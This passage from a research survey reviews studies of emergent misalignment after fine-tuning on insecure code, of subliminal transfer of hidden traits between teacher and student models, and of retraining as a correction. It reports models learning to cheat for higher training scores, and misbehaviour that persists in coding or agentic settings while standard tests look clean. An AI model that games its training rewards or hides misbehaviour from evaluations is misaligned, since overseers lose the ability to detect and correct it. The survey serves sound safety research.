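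If the malicious character comes from pretraining, filtering the corpus might weaken it, but the little evidence available is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining. The amount hardly affected how far misbehaviour spread from an easy task. For a hard task, more misaligned data raised the ratio of this spread to the change in behaviour on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37.

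Researchers also disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that it appears across model families and sizes, but that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It adds that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this to differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

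Correction can also appear more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on helpful, harmless conversations. Adding more conversations reduced misalignment on the standard test, but the models were still misaligned when the prompt set up a coding task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models that had learned to cheat for higher scores in training. Ordinary post-training made these models behave well in chat but not when they acted as agents. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and being bad eliminated the wider misalignment.

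Reading the fine-tuning data often does not reveal whether it will cause such problems. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI models read 32 data sets and predict which of 16 failures would follow. The predictions were well above chance, but not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data.

### Subliminal learning

Insecure code at least contains something wrong, but a trait can also pass between models through data that doesn't mention it. Cloud showed this in 2025 with a different group of colleagues from the gradient routing work. For instance, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared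 in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

Filtering did not prevent subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues' filter checked the format of the number lists and removed 23–38% of them, and that each student model trained on 10,000 of the rest. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), people cannot see the relevant patterns by inspecting the data.

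The transfer depends on the two models having the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some text change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this movement with the teacher's change is

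Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's trait or not at all, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The calculation assumes small changes and a student trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities, but real students are trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote.

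*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who mostly stopped the transfer by leaving out the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written something different. The same paper describes identifying an acquired trait from the student's parameter changes alone.

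A trait can also pass to a student without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still picked up its preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the teacher was built on a different model from the student. Repeated copying doesn't seem to amplify traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits over successive generations of models and found that they usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

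### Retraining or correcting afterwards

These results weaken the case for changing general tendencies by retraining on a corpus with the offending text removed. Such a run would cost as much as any other retraining run, and might leave a model that is harder to correct. Good post-training can achieve a lot with little data. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a chance to misbehave, which reduced the rate of misconduct in three staged tests only from 22% to 15%. Better examples, in which the AI also explained its values, reduced it to about 3%. A much larger set of staged scenarios reduced it to about 1%, and three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well.

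A company that runs its own model can keep testing it and repeat the correction when a new setting exposes a failure. The developer of an open-weight model must get the correction right before release, and users may undo it just by training the model on mathematics. Retraining is therefore easier to justify for open-weight models, but Maini and colleagues got better results with a corpus that labels and explains harmful text than with one that leaves it out. Nobody has shown that this advantage holds at the scale of frontier models.

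Retraining is more practical when the problem comes from a later stage of training. If a small data set of flawed code or another model's outputs has spoiled a model, the developer can return to the version saved before that stage and repeat the stage with different data. This costs a tiny fraction of a new pretraining run and avoids the risk that adding good examples will hide the misbehaviour from standard tests. For subliminal traits, cleaning the old data is unlikely to be enough. Generating new data with a model from a different family is safer, because the evidence so far suggests that hidden traits rarely pass between unrelated models.
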